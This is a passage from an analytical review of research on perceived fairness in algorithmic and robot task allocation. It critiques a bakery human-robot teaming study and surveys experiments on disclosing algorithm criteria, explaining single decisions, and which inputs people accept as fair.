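Fair-equity gap = Ana's outcomes / Ana's inputs − Ben's outcomes / Ben's inputs

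Ana's inputs are 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and Ben's are 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. The football example then works out as follows:

- Full specialisation: 0.8 / 1.2 − 6 / 1.05 = 0.67 − 5.71, a gap of about −5.05
- Even split: 4 / 1.2 − 3.4 / 1.05 = 3.33 − 3.24, a gap of about 0.10

Full specialisation scored perfectly under the Fair algorithm but scores very poorly under the new metric. However, it classes Ana as disadvantaged because she spends the whole session decorating cookies for the rival team, and Ben, who clicks boxes for eight rounds, as overpaid.

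This happens because the inputs are the skills people bring to the job, whatever work they end up doing. Adams, by contrast, counted physical effort as an input. In the bakery, Ben's inputs would be 1.05 whether he spent the session on squares or letters. The new metric therefore does not address the complaint that task difficulty makes the allocation unfair.

Fair-equity also doesn't quite give the faster participants what they wanted, although the researchers say it reflects these participants' wish for work in proportion to their capabilities. Under the metric, a more skilled person gets more of the work they prefer, which may not be the work they are best at. In the second experiment, participants were best at letters but preferred the theme on the squares.

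The Fair-Efficient Algorithm, or FEA, combines fair-equity with efficiency:

FEA's reward = 0.7 × efficiency + 0.3 × (1 − scaled fair-equity gap)

To scale the gap, the researchers took its absolute value and set the smallest and largest values in the first experiment's data to 0 and 1. The weight of 0.7 reflects earlier findings that people want a robot to consider their preferences only if this doesn't harm the team too much. The researchers also looked at an experiment on minimum shares of playing time for weaker players, but neither source implies a particular weight.

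The weight of 0.7 on efficiency can also be misleading. Suppose the two allocations in the example mark the ends of the fairness scale. Full specialisation then earns 0.7 × 0.575 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.40, and the even split earns 0.7 × 0.5625 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.69. Efficiency has more than twice the weight of fairness, but it barely differs between the allocations, so the difference in fairness determines which one earns more.

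### Telling participants what each robot considers

The response to the complaints about difficulty came in the instructions. Before the second experiment, Chang and colleagues told participants that Robot Chris, which ran the Efficient algorithm, considered only the speeds of the two teammates. Robot Pat, which ran FEA, "considers both the decoration cookie speeds and preferences of each themed cookie". (Chris and Pat were the people in the restaurant study, but here they are the robots.)

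This is a very simple form of criteria disclosure. It lists the factors without explaining how Pat weighs them or what either robot is trying to achieve. The sentence about Pat also lacks the word "only", so a participant could still think that Pat made some allowance for difficulty.

The researchers also changed the teams. New simulations had shown that FEA makes little difference when both people prefer the tasks they are good at. It helps most in Mixed teams, where one person prefers the tasks they are better at and the other prefers those they are worse at. In the simulated Mixed teams, the Efficient algorithm never gave the slower person any letters, while FEA did so about 34% of the time. The second experiment used Mixed teams in which the participant was the faster decorator and preferred the theme on the square cookies.

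Seven people took part:

| Statement | Robot Chris (Efficient) | Robot Pat (FEA) |
|---|---|---|
| Working on what you are best at is a fair way to contribute | 6.00 | 6.29 |
| The robot was fair about us working on what we are best at | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Working on what you prefer is a fair way to contribute | 5.71 | 6.00 |
| The robot was fair about us working on what we prefer | 3.71 | 5.14 |
| Overall, the robot allocated the tasks fairly | 4.86 | 5.00 |

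The overall ratings differ by 0.14, or one point in total across seven people. Teams completed 16.30 cookies with Chris and 14.45 with Pat.

The largest difference, 1.43 points, is in the ratings for preferences. Participants knew that Chris ignored preferences and marked it down for that, which looks a little like calibration. But they could have worked this out without any disclosure, because Chris gave them letters in all eight rounds and never the theme they preferred, whereas Pat gave them their preferred theme in 3.57 rounds on average.

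### Did the disclosure work?

The study contains one rough check on what participants believed. At the end, the researchers asked the last four participants which robot had better considered both teammates' preferences and speeds. Two chose Pat and two chose Chris, even though the instructions had said that Chris considered only speed.

It's hard to read much into four answers, although these look bad for the disclosure. If all four people had guessed, an even split would have been the most likely result, and a unanimous vote for Pat would have had a one in sixteen chance. The question also combines two factors and asks which robot did better, so someone who knew that Chris ignored preferences might still have chosen it for making such good use of speed.

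It would have been clearer to ask people which factors they thought each robot used, since a fairness rating alone doesn't show whether someone has misunderstood the robot. Asking this matters even more when robots consider many factors. Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, argue that the more factors influence an allocation, the harder it is for people to understand why they got a particular task.

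The bakery ratings can't settle the matter either. Everyone in the second experiment received the disclosure, so no group did the same work without it. Comparing the two robots doesn't help much, because both came with a disclosure and Chris always went first. Participants had spent eight rounds decorating letters by the time they met Pat, so they may have been more practised, more tired or glad of a change.

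The Efficient robot seems to offer the better comparison between the two experiments, because its algorithm was the same and it went first in both. Its overall rating rose from 2.67 to 4.86 in the experiment where participants knew that it considered only speed. The average overall rating also rose from 3.33 for the Fair robot to 5.00 for FEA, but those are different algorithms working with different kinds of team.

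However, the second experiment involved seven new people in a new kind of team, and the Efficient robot gave all seven the easy cookies in every round while their teammates always got squares. People find it much easier to call an allocation fair when someone else has to do the harder work. The disclosure may have contributed to the 2.19-point rise, but so may the easy work or chance differences between two tiny groups.

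The second experiment surveyed only people in Ana's position, because the slower teammate was software. It therefore has no responses from people in Ben's position, who would have the most to complain about. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether fair-equity would match the views of the less capable teammate.

Two of the teams classed as Mixed may not have been Mixed. In a Mixed team, the slower teammate should prefer letters. The Efficient robot gave these teammates no letters, yet they received their preferred theme in an average of 2.29 rounds. That is 16 rounds across seven teams, which is what one would expect if two of the seven teammates preferred squares.

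The researchers describe their approach as rapid design and testing, and they ran no statistical tests because the groups were so small. This is a reasonable way to find problems with an algorithm, and it did uncover the complaints about difficulty. But in the abstract, the researchers also suggest that people in various types of team will find a robot like FEA fairer and prefer it. The experiment with people covered only one of those types. The researchers asked four participants which robot they would work with next time, and two chose Chris and two chose Pat.

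A better test would randomly assign people to receive the disclosure or not while keeping the robot and the batches the same. It would also need some participants who had to take the squares.

### The evidence cited for the remedy

Earlier research may support disclosure even if the bakery results don't. In the bakery paper, Chang and colleagues cite de Cremer and Tyler (2007), *The effects of trust in authority and procedural fairness on cooperation*, both when they propose transparency as a way to calibrate mental models and when they introduce the new instructions. They describe it as showing that transparency of procedural fairness can increase cooperation.

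de Cremer and Tyler were interested in a different question. In two experiments and two field studies, they examined whether people cooperate more with an authority that uses fair procedures, and whether this depends on how far they trust it. Fair procedures increased cooperation mainly when trust was high. This is a finding about the effect of fair treatment on people's willingness to cooperate. It doesn't tell us whether a list of an algorithm's criteria would correct anyone's beliefs about the algorithm, or change how fair they think it is.

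If the finding does carry over to robots, the remedy may not always work. Ben might respond well to learning that the robot follows a fair procedure if he already trusts it. But if he suspects that the robot is there to make him produce more cookies, hearing that it considers only speed may confirm his suspicion.

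## Whether disclosing the criteria raises fairness ratings

Chang and colleagues told everyone in their second bakery experiment what the robots considered, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of disclosure. Several larger experiments included a group that received no information. In most of them, a general description of how an algorithm decides did little to raise fairness ratings. Explaining a particular decision raised ratings more often, though mainly in hypothetical cases.

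### Four allocations and three screens

*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what would happen if Ben's manager told him the rule. Its 929 participants roughly matched the German population in age, gender and education. A supposed AI allocated four things to them: tasks at work, working-time models, allotment garden plots and kindergarten places. It asked three questions each time. For the work tasks, it asked which task they wanted, what experience they had and whether they preferred to work alone or in a team. A countdown then made it seem that the system was waiting for 40 other people to answer.

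Before the result, participants saw one of three screens:

- **Low transparency:** an empty screen.
- **Balanced transparency:** a plain list of factors. For the work tasks, these were the desired task, experience and qualifications, and preferred work style, which the AI had weighed against available capacity and the needs of the open positions.
- **High transparency:** a description of the optimisation algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of what everyone in the group supposedly wanted.

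In half of the scenarios, participants got what they had asked for. After each result, they rated procedural and distributive fairness on 5-point scales, as well as their trust in the AI, their acceptance of the decision and their willingness to use such a system.

The choice of screen had no overall effect on any of the five ratings, while getting the desired result raised ratings of procedural fairness by 0.83 points and distributive fairness by 1.44. The researchers had expected the plain list to do best, because too little information leaves people guessing and too much can overwhelm them. Some earlier studies, including a 2016 experiment by René Kizilcec, had found this pattern. The researchers had also expected the choice of screen to matter most when people didn't get the result they wanted, but the results supported neither prediction.

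### What the Bayes factors show

In an ordinary significance test, a null result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. Esch and colleagues wanted to tell these apart, so they calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if transparency matters / probability of the data if it doesn't

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if transparency has an effect as if it has none, and 0.1 means the reverse. The researchers decided in advance to treat values of at least 5 or at most 0.2 as conclusive. For transparency, the value was about 0.003 for acceptance and lower still for both kinds of fairness. A value of 0.003 means the data are about 330 times as likely if transparency has no effect. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now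 see about a 0.3% chance that transparency affects acceptance.

This result is less conclusive than it sounds. A Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes assumed in the model that includes an effect, and Esch and colleagues used their software's default settings, which allow a wide range of sizes. Because that range includes large effects as well as small ones, the Bayes factor can favor "no effect" even when a small effect exists. The paper's summary of results gives sizes for the effects of the outcome and the type of task, but not for transparency. Still, about 310 people saw each screen and each rated four decisions, so a difference of a quarter of a point should have been easy to detect.

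A bigger problem is that people with the empty screen could already guess what the AI considered. It had just asked participants about their desired task, experience and work style, and the plain list named the same three factors, so the list probably changed few mental models. Ben's program never asked him anything. He might believe that it rewards seniority or favours the manager's friends, and a list of factors could change his beliefs much more.

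### Mechanical tasks and human ones

Participants also rated each task on a scale from entirely human (0) to entirely mechanical (100). The average ratings were 44 for kindergarten places, 46 for work tasks and 50 for garden plots, but individual ratings varied widely. People who rated a task as more mechanical found the AI slightly fairer. A rating one standard deviation higher, or nearly 30 points, was associated with scores 0.09 points higher for procedural fairness and 0.11 points higher for distributive fairness. The link with distributive fairness was stronger among people who did not get what they wanted.

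The screens did seem to matter in one case. Among people who got an unwanted result after seeing the technical explanation (Bayes factor 13,332) or the empty screen (53), those who considered the task human gave clearly lower distributive ratings than those who considered it mechanical. Among those who saw the plain list, there was negligible evidence of this difference (1.14). Perhaps the list reassured people who doubted that a machine could do a human job, because it mentioned personal matters such as work style.

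This pattern would be interesting if it held up, but the statistics look odd. The Bayes factor for the whole pattern is about 5 × 10¹⁶, far larger than for any of the separate links it compares, even though a difference between two links is normally harder to establish than the links themselves. It would be better to replicate the pattern before relying on it.

A result about work tasks may also be due to chance. The technical explanation's effect on procedural fairness ratings, relative to the empty screen, was 0.17 points lower for work tasks than for kindergarten places. This was one of about 180 comparisons between scenarios, and roughly nine of those would come out significant by chance, so it is weak evidence that designers of AI teammates should avoid neural network diagrams.

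The experiment is a limited test of whether people can get too much information, because the technical screen differed from the list in more than length. It combined material that few people would follow with a table that could have been quite useful, since someone who wanted the most popular task could see why they might miss out. If the diagram put people off and the table helped them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

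### Workers on a platform

Esch's participants knew that the allocations would not affect them. *Transparency Fallacy* (2025) describes an experiment in which people did the work they were allocated. The 234 participants came from Prolific, a website where people complete online studies for money, and more than half of them did digital work every day. They used a prototype platform on which an algorithm supposedly chose short studies for them. There was no algorithm, and everyone got the same studies.

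The platform had four versions. One gave no information. Another listed how long each study took and how many points it earned. A third showed a pop-up about how the algorithm matched people with studies and monitored their work, and participants had to tick a box to get past it. The fourth had both the list and the pop-up.

| Version | Overall fairness (1–7) | Distributive fairness (1–5) | Informational fairness (1–5) |
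|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 4.76 | 3.48 | 3.17 |
| Time and points | 4.86 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Explanation of the algorithm | 4.87 | 3.44 | 3.19 |
| Both | 4.95 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

Showing people the time required and the points offered raised their ratings of distributive fairness by about 0.4 points, a small to moderate effect. But this information describes what people will give and get, not the criteria the algorithm uses. Without it, they have little basis for judging whether the reward is fair. Ben already knows how many batches he gets and how tedious they are, so he has less to gain from this kind of information.

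The explanation alone had no visible effect on any measure. It did not raise even informational fairness, which measures how well people feel they have been kept informed. A group that received an explanation should score higher on that scale almost by definition. The averages of 3.19 and 3.17 suggest that the pop-up made very little impression, regardless of the tick box.

In an earlier test, 119 other people rated the version with the explanation as more transparent than the one without information (5.0 versus 4.2 on a 7-point scale). But they saw all four designs together, which makes differences easy to spot, while participants in the main experiment saw only one. Even in the earlier test, people rated the explanation as less transparent than the list of times and points, which scored 6.0.

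People who received both kinds of information rated informational fairness higher than those who received none (p = 0.029), perhaps because an explanation makes more sense alongside the figures it explains. However, the test across all four groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.076), so the difference could be due to chance.

The written comments help explain why overall fairness ratings barely moved. Participants already thought the allocation was fair, most often because they believed it took their preferences into account. One person who had seen no explanation wrote that it was "based on the information you provided to the algorithms", but the allocation did not use that information. These participants gave good ratings because they misunderstood how the platform worked, and an accurate explanation might well have lowered those ratings.

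Reactions other than fairness ratings also matter on platforms. In *The double-edged sword effect of algorithmic transparency*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied whether gig workers disengage from their work, and distinguished transparency about an algorithm's process from transparency about its purpose.

### Applicants who thought it was real

People might pay more attention to an explanation if they want something from the algorithm. In *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024) invited Prolific users in Britain to apply to join a pool of participants for well-paid market studies. The company was fictitious and the decisions were random, but the 801 applicants didn't find this out until the end.

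Before applying, some applicants read that an algorithm would review their demographic criteria and their mindset, and would use data on earlier successful applicants to assess how well they fitted the pool. Others read only that an algorithm would decide. The table shows how much the explanation changed ratings on 7-point scales. Each figure for accepted applicants is the sum of two of the researchers' estimates.

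| Kind of fairness | Rejected applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | +0.48 | +0.53 |
| Procedural | +0.21 | −0.02 |
| Distributive | +0.04 | −0.14 |

Only the effect on informational fairness was statistically significant. This shows that people noticed the explanation, whereas they seem to have missed the pop-up on the prototype platform. But people can think an organisation has explained its procedure without thinking the procedure is fair. The estimate for procedural fairness among rejected applicants has a standard error of 0.14, so the true effect could be between slightly negative and nearly half a point.

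The content of the explanation may have kept procedural ratings lower. An applicant who learns that an algorithm considers demographics is better informed, but may now object to that criterion. Ochmann and colleagues didn't vary the criteria, so their experiment can't separate the effect of disclosing them from the effect of people's opinions of them.

Acceptance raised ratings of distributive fairness by more than 3 points on the same scale, and the effects of the explanation were tiny by comparison. The explanation also did not help rejected applicants significantly more than accepted ones. This agrees with Esch and colleagues, who found no evidence that transparency matters more after a bad result.

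### Reasons for a single decision

Studies that gave people a reason for one decision had more favourable results. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) asked 921 Austrians of working age to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, being asked interview questions that felt too personal, and then being rejected by email. Half of the participants were told that an AI had conducted the interview and made the selection, and the other half that a human recruiter had.

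Some of the emails gave no reason. In the others, the company explained that the top candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field, along with senior management and industry experience. The ratings are on a 5-point scale:

| What participants rated | AI, no reason | AI, with reason | Human, no reason | Human, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
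| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Interpersonal treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |

Giving a reason raised the AI's fairness rating to about the same level as that of a recruiter who gave none. All the ratings were still well below the midpoint of 3, so the AI seemed less unfair when it gave a reason, but still not fair.

The gain in process fairness looks like another case of bleedover. The reason concerned the other candidates' qualifications, not the intrusive interview questions, yet people rated the fairness of the process 0.40 points higher. They may have taken a sensible reason as a sign that the rest of the process was sensible too.

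The disclosed reason was also a good one. The applicant had lost to people with far more experience. This is evidence that the decision was right, as well as an explanation of how the AI made it. An email explaining that the AI preferred candidates who play golf would disclose just as much, but it would probably not improve anyone's opinion of the process. The experiment therefore shows that a persuasive justification raises ratings, but it is weaker evidence that disclosure alone does.

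### A rule and its application

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) compared disclosing the criteria with explaining single decisions in an experiment with 4,250 people in Germany.

Participants read about three decisions by public authorities. An asylum seeker wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate wanted to join a master's programme. Some participants learned only the result. Others also read that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", which is an explanation in form only. A third group saw the criteria, and a fourth saw the criteria and an explanation of how they applied to the person in the story.

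The individual reasons raised perceived fairness compared with both no reasons and the more abstract ones. They helped automated decisions more than human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between them. This is the best evidence that the distinction between a rule and its application matters, because the other circumstances were the same and each group had more than 400 people. But participants were judging other people's cases, and Ben himself might dislike being told exactly how much slower he is than Ana.

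### Two studies of grading

The largest gain in fairness ratings comes from the third study in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* (Chai, Ma and colleagues, 2024), in which 145 college students in China read descriptions of AI and teacher grading. Some read that the grade would come with a note explaining its basis, and others read that there would be no explanation. None of them saw an actual explanation. In the first of three grading situations, the AI's average fairness rating was 6.03 with the promise of a note and 4.40 without it, and the differences in the other two were nearly as large.

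These students had no grade to be disappointed by and no explanation to disagree with. They were rating a policy of giving explanations, and unsurprisingly preferred it to a policy of refusing them. Being told explicitly that there would be no explanation may also have made its absence more noticeable than usual.

*Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, Fan and Qi, 2026) tested the effect of giving an actual reason for a grade. In the study, 250 seventh-graders in China imagined getting 6 out of 10 for their maths homework from either a teacher or an AI. Some were told that they had lost 4 points for skipping steps and leaving out key derivations. This explanation raised fairness ratings for the teacher from 3.17 to 3.99 on a 5-point scale, but those for the AI only from 2.86 to 3.11. The paper reports the rise for the AI as significant in one analysis but not in another, and with groups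 of this size, a difference of 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

Giving a reason widened the gap between human and AI here, whereas it narrowed the gap in the Austrian and German experiments. But the researchers assigned only one whole class to each of the four conditions, so differences between the classes, such as how much students liked their maths teacher, could have produced the same result. This is therefore weak evidence against the two larger studies.

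*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 samples totaling 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust. Because those ratings start lower, giving reasons has more room to raise them. But the meta-analysis concerns reactions to the algorithms themselves, not to disclosure. An average across disclosure studies would be hard to interpret anyway, because "disclosure" can mean a list of factors, a diagram or the promise of a note.

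### Why the results differ

The table compares what people learned about the algorithm in each experiment and how their fairness ratings changed.

| Study | What people learned | When | Situation | Change in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esch and colleagues | Factors or technical details | Before the result | Simulated allocation | No overall effect |
| *Transparency Fallacy* | How the algorithm matches and monitors | Before the tasks appeared | Short tasks on a prototype | None from the explanation alone |
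| Ochmann and colleagues | Factors and use of past data | Before the result | Application that seemed real | Informational fairness only |
| Malin and colleagues | Why other candidates did better | With the result | Imagined rejection | Up 0.32 to 0.52 of a point |
| Henning and Langenbach | Criteria, with or without their application | With the result | Other people's cases | Higher with individual reasons |
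| Chai and colleagues | That an explanation would come | With the result | Imagined grading | Up 1.4 to 1.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Why they lost points | With the result | Imagined grade | Up 0.25, possibly chance |

The difference between general criteria and reasons for one decision fits the results fairly well, since general descriptions did little and individual reasons mostly helped. A reason also explains how the criteria led to the decision, which a list leaves the reader to work out. To get from "considers only speed" to "gave me squares because Ana is faster at letters", Ben has to know both people's speeds and work out the best combination.

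Timing could explain the same pattern, because the studies that gave general descriptions did so before the result, while the others gave information with it. People may not care how a system works until it disappoints them. But van den Bos and colleagues concluded that whatever people learn first has more influence on their judgement, which would favour early disclosure. Henning and Langenbach presented both abstract and individual reasons together with the result and still found a difference, so timing can't fully explain the pattern. An experiment that gave the same text to some people before the result and to others after it would help show how much timing matters.

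What people had at stake explains less of the difference in results. Explanations produced the clearest gains in imaginary cases, but the allocations in the experiment by Esch and colleagues were hypothetical too, and the information had no overall effect there. None of the experiments gave an individual reason to people who believed they had really lost something, which is Ben's situation every round.

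The experiments also differ in how much the comparison group could guess without disclosure. People who have just answered three questions can guess the criteria, but someone who receives only a rejection can't guess that the successful candidates had 15 years of experience. A disclosure that repeats what people already believe is unlikely to change their ratings.

These results are hard to interpret further without knowing what participants understood from the text. Esch and colleagues used attention checks, which show that people were reading the questionnaire but not that they understood the list. Ochmann and colleagues made applicants identify whether an algorithm or an employee would evaluate them, and asked how transparent the decision seemed. The explanation raised the transparency rating from 3.93 to 4.55 out of 7. Neither study tested whether participants could name the factors afterwards,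 and clearer wording would help only if they couldn't.

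## Which criteria and forms of explanation people accept

People can understand which criteria an algorithm uses and still object to them. Esch and colleagues listed factors for work tasks that were hard to object to, such as experience. If Ben learned that his program also considered his age, he might well rate it as less fair. In surveys, relevance to the decision best predicts which inputs people accept. The form of an explanation seems to matter mainly when people can compare several forms.

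### When disclosure lowers ratings

In *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* (2020), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that runs behavioural experiments, used transfers of money to measure disapproval. Participants playing bankers chose between two banks that assessed loan applications differently. Bank A used financial information such as salary and debt, and paid the banker £5. Bank B used advanced computing and more personal information, and paid £6.50. Another participant could then move money from one banker to the other. Moving 75p from B to A made their pay equal, so moving more than that counted as punishing the banker who chose B.

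With this neutral description, 17.5% of spectators punished Bank B. Other versions warned that Bank B's data might be linked to gender or ethnicity, or that it included social media use, and that some groups might therefore get different amounts of credit. In those versions, 33.0% punished it.

The gender version gave salary and occupation as examples of such data. But Bank A also used salary, and its description contained no warning. Spectators were probably reacting more to the warning about unequal credit than to the inputs.

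Spectators who thought Bank B was more accurate were less likely to take money from it. However, asking those who doubted this to assume it was more accurate did not change their decisions in the gender and ethnicity versions.

### What makes an input seem fair

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Participants rated whether it was fair to use each of ten inputs in bail decisions. The table shows how the 196 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk rated seven of these inputs.

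| Input | Example question to the defendant | Share calling it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Is the charge a misdemeanour or a felony? | 95% |
| Own criminal history | How often have you violated parole? | 94% |
| Substance abuse | Did you use hard drugs as a juvenile? | 68% |
| Personality | Can you "sweet talk" people? | 46% |
| Neighbourhood safety | Is there much crime where you live? | 30% |
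| Criminal history of family and friends | How many of your friends have been arrested? | 26% |
| Education and school behaviour | What were your grades? | 21% |

Participants also rated eight properties of each input, including whether it was relevant to the decision, whether courts could assess it reliably, whether it was private, and whether a person could change it by choice ("volitionality").

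Relevance had by far the strongest link with fairness. Each extra point of relevance on the 7-point scale multiplied the odds that someone would accept an input by 2.47, which would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to 71%. Each extra point of volitionality multiplied the odds by only 1.18, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. Moving from the bottom of the volitionality scale to the top would multiply the odds by about 2.7 (1.18⁶), only slightly more than one extra point of relevance would.

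People also considered inputs fairer if they thought the inputs were reliable or could cause a defendant to breach bail, and less fair if they thought using them could create a vicious cycle. Whether an input might harm legally protected groups had no significant effect after controlling for the other properties.

People disagreed a lot about the properties, but a single statistical model predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness judgements from their ratings of the properties. The researchers concluded that people reason in similar ways but start from different beliefs about the inputs. If that also holds in the bakery, Ben and his manager might both think only relevant inputs are fair, but disagree about whether speed in a short practice round is relevant to a whole shift.

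Calling an input "relevant for making this decision" is close to calling it appropriate, so explaining fairness judgements by relevance risks circularity. Someone who dislikes an input for another reason might call it irrelevant. *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) reduced this problem by replacing relevance with a more factual property, whether the input increases accuracy. The study involved 2,157 people and six kinds of decision, including loans, insurance and hospital care. With some exceptions, beliefs about accuracy alone predicted fairness judgements better than any combination of the other seven properties. People may still convince themselves that an input they dislike is inaccurate, but the original finding clearly wasn't limited to bail.

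### Selectors and workers

Most people who answer such surveys will never face the decision they are asked about. In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied people who believed an algorithm had just decided whether to hire them to label dog breeds in photos. The researchers asked 114 "selectors" to compare two of the three algorithms below and recommend one.

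| Algorithm | Inputs | Stated accuracy, small gaps | Stated accuracy, large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance on a labelling test | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | The same, plus eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 3 | The same, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

In a pilot survey, people rated eyesight and age as relevant to the job but outside a person's control. They considered parents' occupation and income neither relevant nor controllable.

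Another 1,404 people, the "workers", took the labelling test and then heard whether they got the job. The researchers hired people at random, without any algorithm.

Selectors recommended the more accurate algorithm in each pair and judged Algorithm 3 fairer than the other two. Workers who got the job were roughly indifferent between the algorithms. Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures were more satisfied with Algorithms 2 and 3 than with Algorithm 1 and thought the decisions of those two more justified, but their fairness ratings of the three algorithms did not differ significantly. Rejected workers who did not see the figures rated all three about equally.

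Each worker also received a $1 bonus and could share it with the selector who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. Among rejected workers who did not see the accuracy figures, fewer shared anything if the algorithm had used their parents' occupation and income. Seeing the figures made workers more generous under Algorithm 3, but when the accuracy gaps were large, they still shared more often under Algorithm 2.

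The two groups seem to differ. Selectors accepted an input if it improved accuracy, while rejected workers also wanted to see how it related to the job. But the evidence for the workers' view comes mainly from the bonus, and someone may keep a dollar for reasons unrelated to fairness. The questions also differed. Selectors had to choose between two algorithms, which draws attention to accuracy, whereas workers rated only their own experience.

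Workers with poor eyesight gave ratings about 1 point lower on a 5-point scale than other workers for fairness, justification and satisfaction, although the difference in fairness ratings was not significant among rejected workers. This is the result closest to Ben's situation. He may feel the same way about speed, which is obviously relevant but puts him at a disadvantage.

However, the researchers asked about eyesight only when the algorithm supposedly used it, so they can't compare these workers with people who had poor eyesight but faced Algorithm 1. Someone who struggles to see the photos may dislike the job whatever the algorithm considers.

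### Saying what the algorithm ignores

A disclosure can also tell people what an algorithm leaves out. In *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024) showed 575 American employees a notice about a company's hiring algorithms. Every version said that the algorithms were designed to be fair with respect to race, gender, age and other protected characteristics. One version added that the algorithms did not consider these characteristics and remained "blind" to them. This addition raised the average procedural fairness rating from 3.35 to 3.57 on a 5-point scale.

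Another version of the notice promised equal opportunities, for example that qualified black and white applicants would have similar chances of an interview. The researchers report that this lowered overall fairness ratings compared with the basic notice, but the average ratings were 3.45 with the promise and 3.43 without it. Their regression compares each notice with the average of all four, not with the basic one, so it is safer to conclude that the promise made no difference.

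Computer scientists generally consider blindness a weak safeguard because other inputs can carry the same information, as postcode often does for ethnicity. A bank could therefore truthfully say that its algorithm is blind to ethnicity or warn that its data might be linked to ethnicity. The two experiments suggest that people would react very differently to these two descriptions of the same algorithm.

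Removing sensitive inputs may not be enough to make a decision seem fair. In *Perception of fairness in algorithmic decisions*, Kleanthous, Kasinidou and colleagues (2022) studied future software developers and found that sensitive attributes were the most likely cause of perceived unfairness, but that decisions based on appropriate factors could still seem unfair.

### Differences between groups

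Political views affect how strictly people judge the inputs an algorithm uses. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 Americans to rate the fairness of using eight inputs in bail decisions. In the researchers' model, very conservative participants' ratings were almost a point higher on a 7-point scale than those of very liberal participants. But people across the political spectrum ranked the inputs in nearly the same order.

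Ratings of some inputs varied with personal experience. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than others did. Only about 48 participants had attended one, and the survey can't show that the hearing changed their minds.

Age, gender and education made little difference in that survey. Albach also found significant demographic differences for only five of 56 inputs. But *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that younger, more educated and male respondents see automated decisions as fairer. These findings are compatible, because people can differ in how fair they find automated decisions and still agree about which inputs are relevant.

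More recent work also suggests that differing beliefs about facts explain some moral disagreements. According to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, people disagree about algorithms that favour historically marginalised groups partly because they disagree about who belongs to those groups.

How far these findings apply across countries is much less clear. Both surveys by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues and the two hiring experiments recruited participants only in the United States. In their 2018 survey paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expected the way people reason about inputs to depend on cultural norms.

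### Four ways to explain a decision

Binns and colleagues kept the inputs the same and varied how the explanation presented them. They compared four styles:

- Input influence: how strongly each factor counted for or against the person, such as minus 7 for existing debts.
- Sensitivity: what would have changed the result, such as an extra £2,000 of income.
- Case-based: a similar person from the past, such as Claire, the driver in Sarah's insurance case.
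- Demographic: how often people of the same age, gender or occupation get this result.

In the laboratory, participants often objected to judging one person by another. They said there might have been other reasons for a past employee's poor performance after a promotion, and the new applicant might do better. Case-based explanations are open to this objection because they justify a decision by comparing the applicant with a single other person. They also don't tell people what they could do differently. One participant approved of a loan refusal because the sensitivity explanation offered alternatives, such as borrowing less.

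The researchers then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each read 12 cases and saw either one style of explanation throughout or none. The styles made little difference, apart from one effect on how fair the process seemed for loans and one on whether the factors seemed appropriate.

In the second study, 65 people saw all four explanation styles applied to the same person, as if four lenders or insurers had each refused that person. This time the style affected ratings of the process and the factors for both loans and insurance. Participants consistently rated case-based explanations lower than sensitivity ones.

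People therefore disliked case-based explanations mainly when they could compare them with other styles. The researchers suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and focus more on the case being decided. The second experiment also had no condition without an explanation, so it doesn't show that a case-based explanation is worse than none.

Later research supports the appeal of explanations that people can act on. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) had about 200 people rate explanations of what would have led to a different result. Satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change was feasible and whether people trusted it to work. Participants tended to judge each explanation as good or bad overall, without clearly separating its fairness from its other qualities, so this is weaker evidence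 about fairness itself.

### One sentence, three ways

Suppose Ben's manager plans to tell him, "The program considers only your decorating speeds." Nobody has tested how people in Ben's position react to this sentence, but the research suggests how he might react to three other versions of it.

Suppose Ana and Ben are told, "The program considers only your decorating speeds, because they determine how many cookies the two of you finish." Based on the surveys of inputs, this explanation should raise Ben's rating if he hadn't realised why speed was relevant. The eyesight result suggests that he will still like the rule less than Ana does, because he is the slower decorator.

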